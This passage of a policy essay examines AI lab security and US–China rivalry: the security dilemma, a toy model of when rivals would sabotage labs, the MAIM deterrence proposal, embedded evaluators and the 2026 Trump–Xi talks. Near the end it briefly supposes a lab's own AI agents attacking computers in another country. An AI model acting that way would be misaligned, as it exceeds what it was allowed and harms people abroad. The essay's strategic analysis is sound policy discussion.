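Steps that one country takes to protect itself can look like preparations for attack to another, which then arms itself in turn. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, and *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for leaving it out of his thinking about China. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics. The report warned that Chinese leaders who believed American companies were close to AGI might move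 against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

Secrecy could make this worse. A government that can't tell how far a rival has got has to guess, and officials who worry about surprise will tend to guess high. A simple rule shows how. Let *q* be the chance, in a rival's eyes, that a lab is about to give its country a decisive advantage. Let *L* be what the rival would lose if that happened, and *C* the cost of sabotaging the lab, including any retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when

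q > C / L

Suppose launching a cyberattack would harm the rival a tenth as much as the loss it fears, and launching a missile strike eight tenths as much. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that it will suffer that loss if it doesn't attack. It would then launch the cyberattack once *q* passed 10%, but the missiles only above 80%. Hardening a lab's computers removes the cyberattack option. Hiding the lab's progress affects *q*. A rival that could see that progress clearly would keep *q* near zero until something alarming happened, whereas one that saw nothing might hold it at 25% for years.

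| | Rival can see the lab's progress | Rival can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to sabotage** | Cyberattacks only when the lab nears a breakthrough | Cyberattacks at any time, on suspicion |
| **Hard to sabotage** | Missiles only if the rival is nearly certain | Missiles after a serious false alarm |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between making a lab harder to break into and hiding its progress, which people often treat as the same thing. Limits on copying weights, for example, improve security without concealing how capable a model is. The SL4 and SL5 rules for protecting insights do conceal progress, since they restrict publications, travel and conversation.

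### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote a strategy for superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed deterrence based on the threat of sabotage and called it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

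*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded, and could dominate them, or lost control of what it built. The rivals would therefore try to stop it. They could ruin its training runs with covert cyberattacks and, if that failed, attack its power plants or data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper argues that this already roughly describes the world, because data centers are easy targets. To make this deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and let each other see more of what they are doing. It also recommends that states guard model weights against terrorists, so it does not treat good security as a threat to deterrence in itself.

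*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than racing because it slows both sides. But deterrence would probably only delay progress, and it carries a risk of war. According to the paper, lab security matters most at the point where AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Only the threat of ballistic attack would then remain, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". SL5 is meant to make a lab about that resistant.

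Other critics doubt that states can observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Arnold has argued that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellite images can show how many data centers a country has, but a model's capability depends heavily on methods, and DeepSeek's early 2025 model surprised many people who had been tracking chip counts. Automated research would make capability even harder to judge, because a lab could make a year's progress with no change in its hardware visible by satellite.

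Hendrycks has defended deterrence against critics as the best option available. The most persuasive reply to doubts about whether rivals can observe each other's progress is that they need to know who *could* make a bid for dominance more than they need to know exactly what each lab has. Automated AI research takes hundreds of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. A rival could therefore rule out most projects, though it could not tell from this evidence which of the remaining few was close to succeeding.

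Spying fills some of the gap today. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Gladstone report that Arnold relied on, asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. If so, Beijing can see much of their work, and strict security would stop that. But leaving labs open to reassure Beijing would be a very bad trade, because a spy who can watch a model closely can often copy it too.

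Each side could instead deliberately show the other certain facts. IFP recommends forming a consortium of government and industry to develop *verification* technology (tools that let an outsider confirm what a data center is doing) and building a fully verifiable data center. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute that don't require the other country's consent. None of this is ready, and labs could reach SL4 or SL5 before it is. During that interval, a lab could reduce suspicion with little effort by continuing to publish test results for its unreleased models, although this would also help thieves identify which models are worth stealing.

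### Power in a few hands

Some people object to the leading labs keeping sole control of their models. IFP warns that if a leading company automates its research, its internal models could pull ahead of those the public can buy, giving the company great economic power or an advantage in cyberattacks and persuasion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and to entrusting so much power to Amodei, whose company is winning the race and preparing to go public. On this view, a leak might even be healthy, because two rivals with the same model could keep each other in check.

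But theft is a poor way to spread power. The most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, which has good reasons to keep the model to itself. The public would gain nothing, and an unaccountable state agency would hold power that only the company had before. The rivals might restrain each other, but they would have less time to be careful. Governments can spread the benefits more deliberately by requiring access for outside researchers or competition between suppliers.

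Some security measures also restrain the people who run a lab. If two people must approve any access to the weights, a chief executive can't secretly use an unreleased model for private ends without an accomplice. Compartmentalization has the opposite effect, because fewer people are in a position to witness misuse. Dean's forecast had the number of people with broad access falling from about 2,000 to 100.

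Outsiders already find it hard to check what labs do, and strict security makes it harder by adding confidentiality agreements, reviews of what staff publish, and reports with the important parts blacked out. Amodei's answer is *embedded evaluators*, people from an independent organization such as METR who have ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Government supervisors who work inside large banks are a precedent. Anthropic committed to this arrangement on its own in September and had begun it by November. The White House accord encouraged other companies to do something similar.

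Evaluators seem to add little risk of leaks. If each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a year, as assumed earlier, adding 20 evaluators to 200 employees lowers the chance that the secret survives the year from 82% to 80%. The evaluators' independence is a bigger problem, because a company that invites them in by choice can also limit what they see or ask them to leave. IFP wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Amodei's proposed law would include embedded evaluators, making them harder to dismiss.

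### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times during the year. At their May meeting in Beijing, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

When Xi came to Washington in late September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). The two governments did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and the White House said they would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

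Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after Washington had tightened its chip rules (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said afterward that there would be "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

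Beijing's public tone changed during the autumn. In mid-September it dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" and seemed more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Three days before the Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, jacquesthibs notes, and Zhipu wants its next model to train itself. Still, Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) suggests that China's industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

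The reported outcomes of the three meetings don't cover lab security, stolen weights or distillation. Washington has addressed these issues through its own accusations, bills and threatened sanctions, while Beijing has been considering separate protections for its labs. The incident channel could matter indirectly. If a cyberattack shut down a data center, or a lab's own agents attacked computers in the other country, officials could use the channel to ask about it before assuming the other government was responsible.

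Whether tighter American security would help or hurt later talks depends on what Beijing thinks it is being offered. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that slows both countries. Tighter lab security combined with chip controls could look very much like permanent second place to Beijing. Anthropic, however, expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. This view has some merit, because a government that can steal the results of American research has less reason to bargain for a share of them.

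A promise not to steal would be easy to make but hard to check. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Within a few years, American officials accused China of breaking the agreement.
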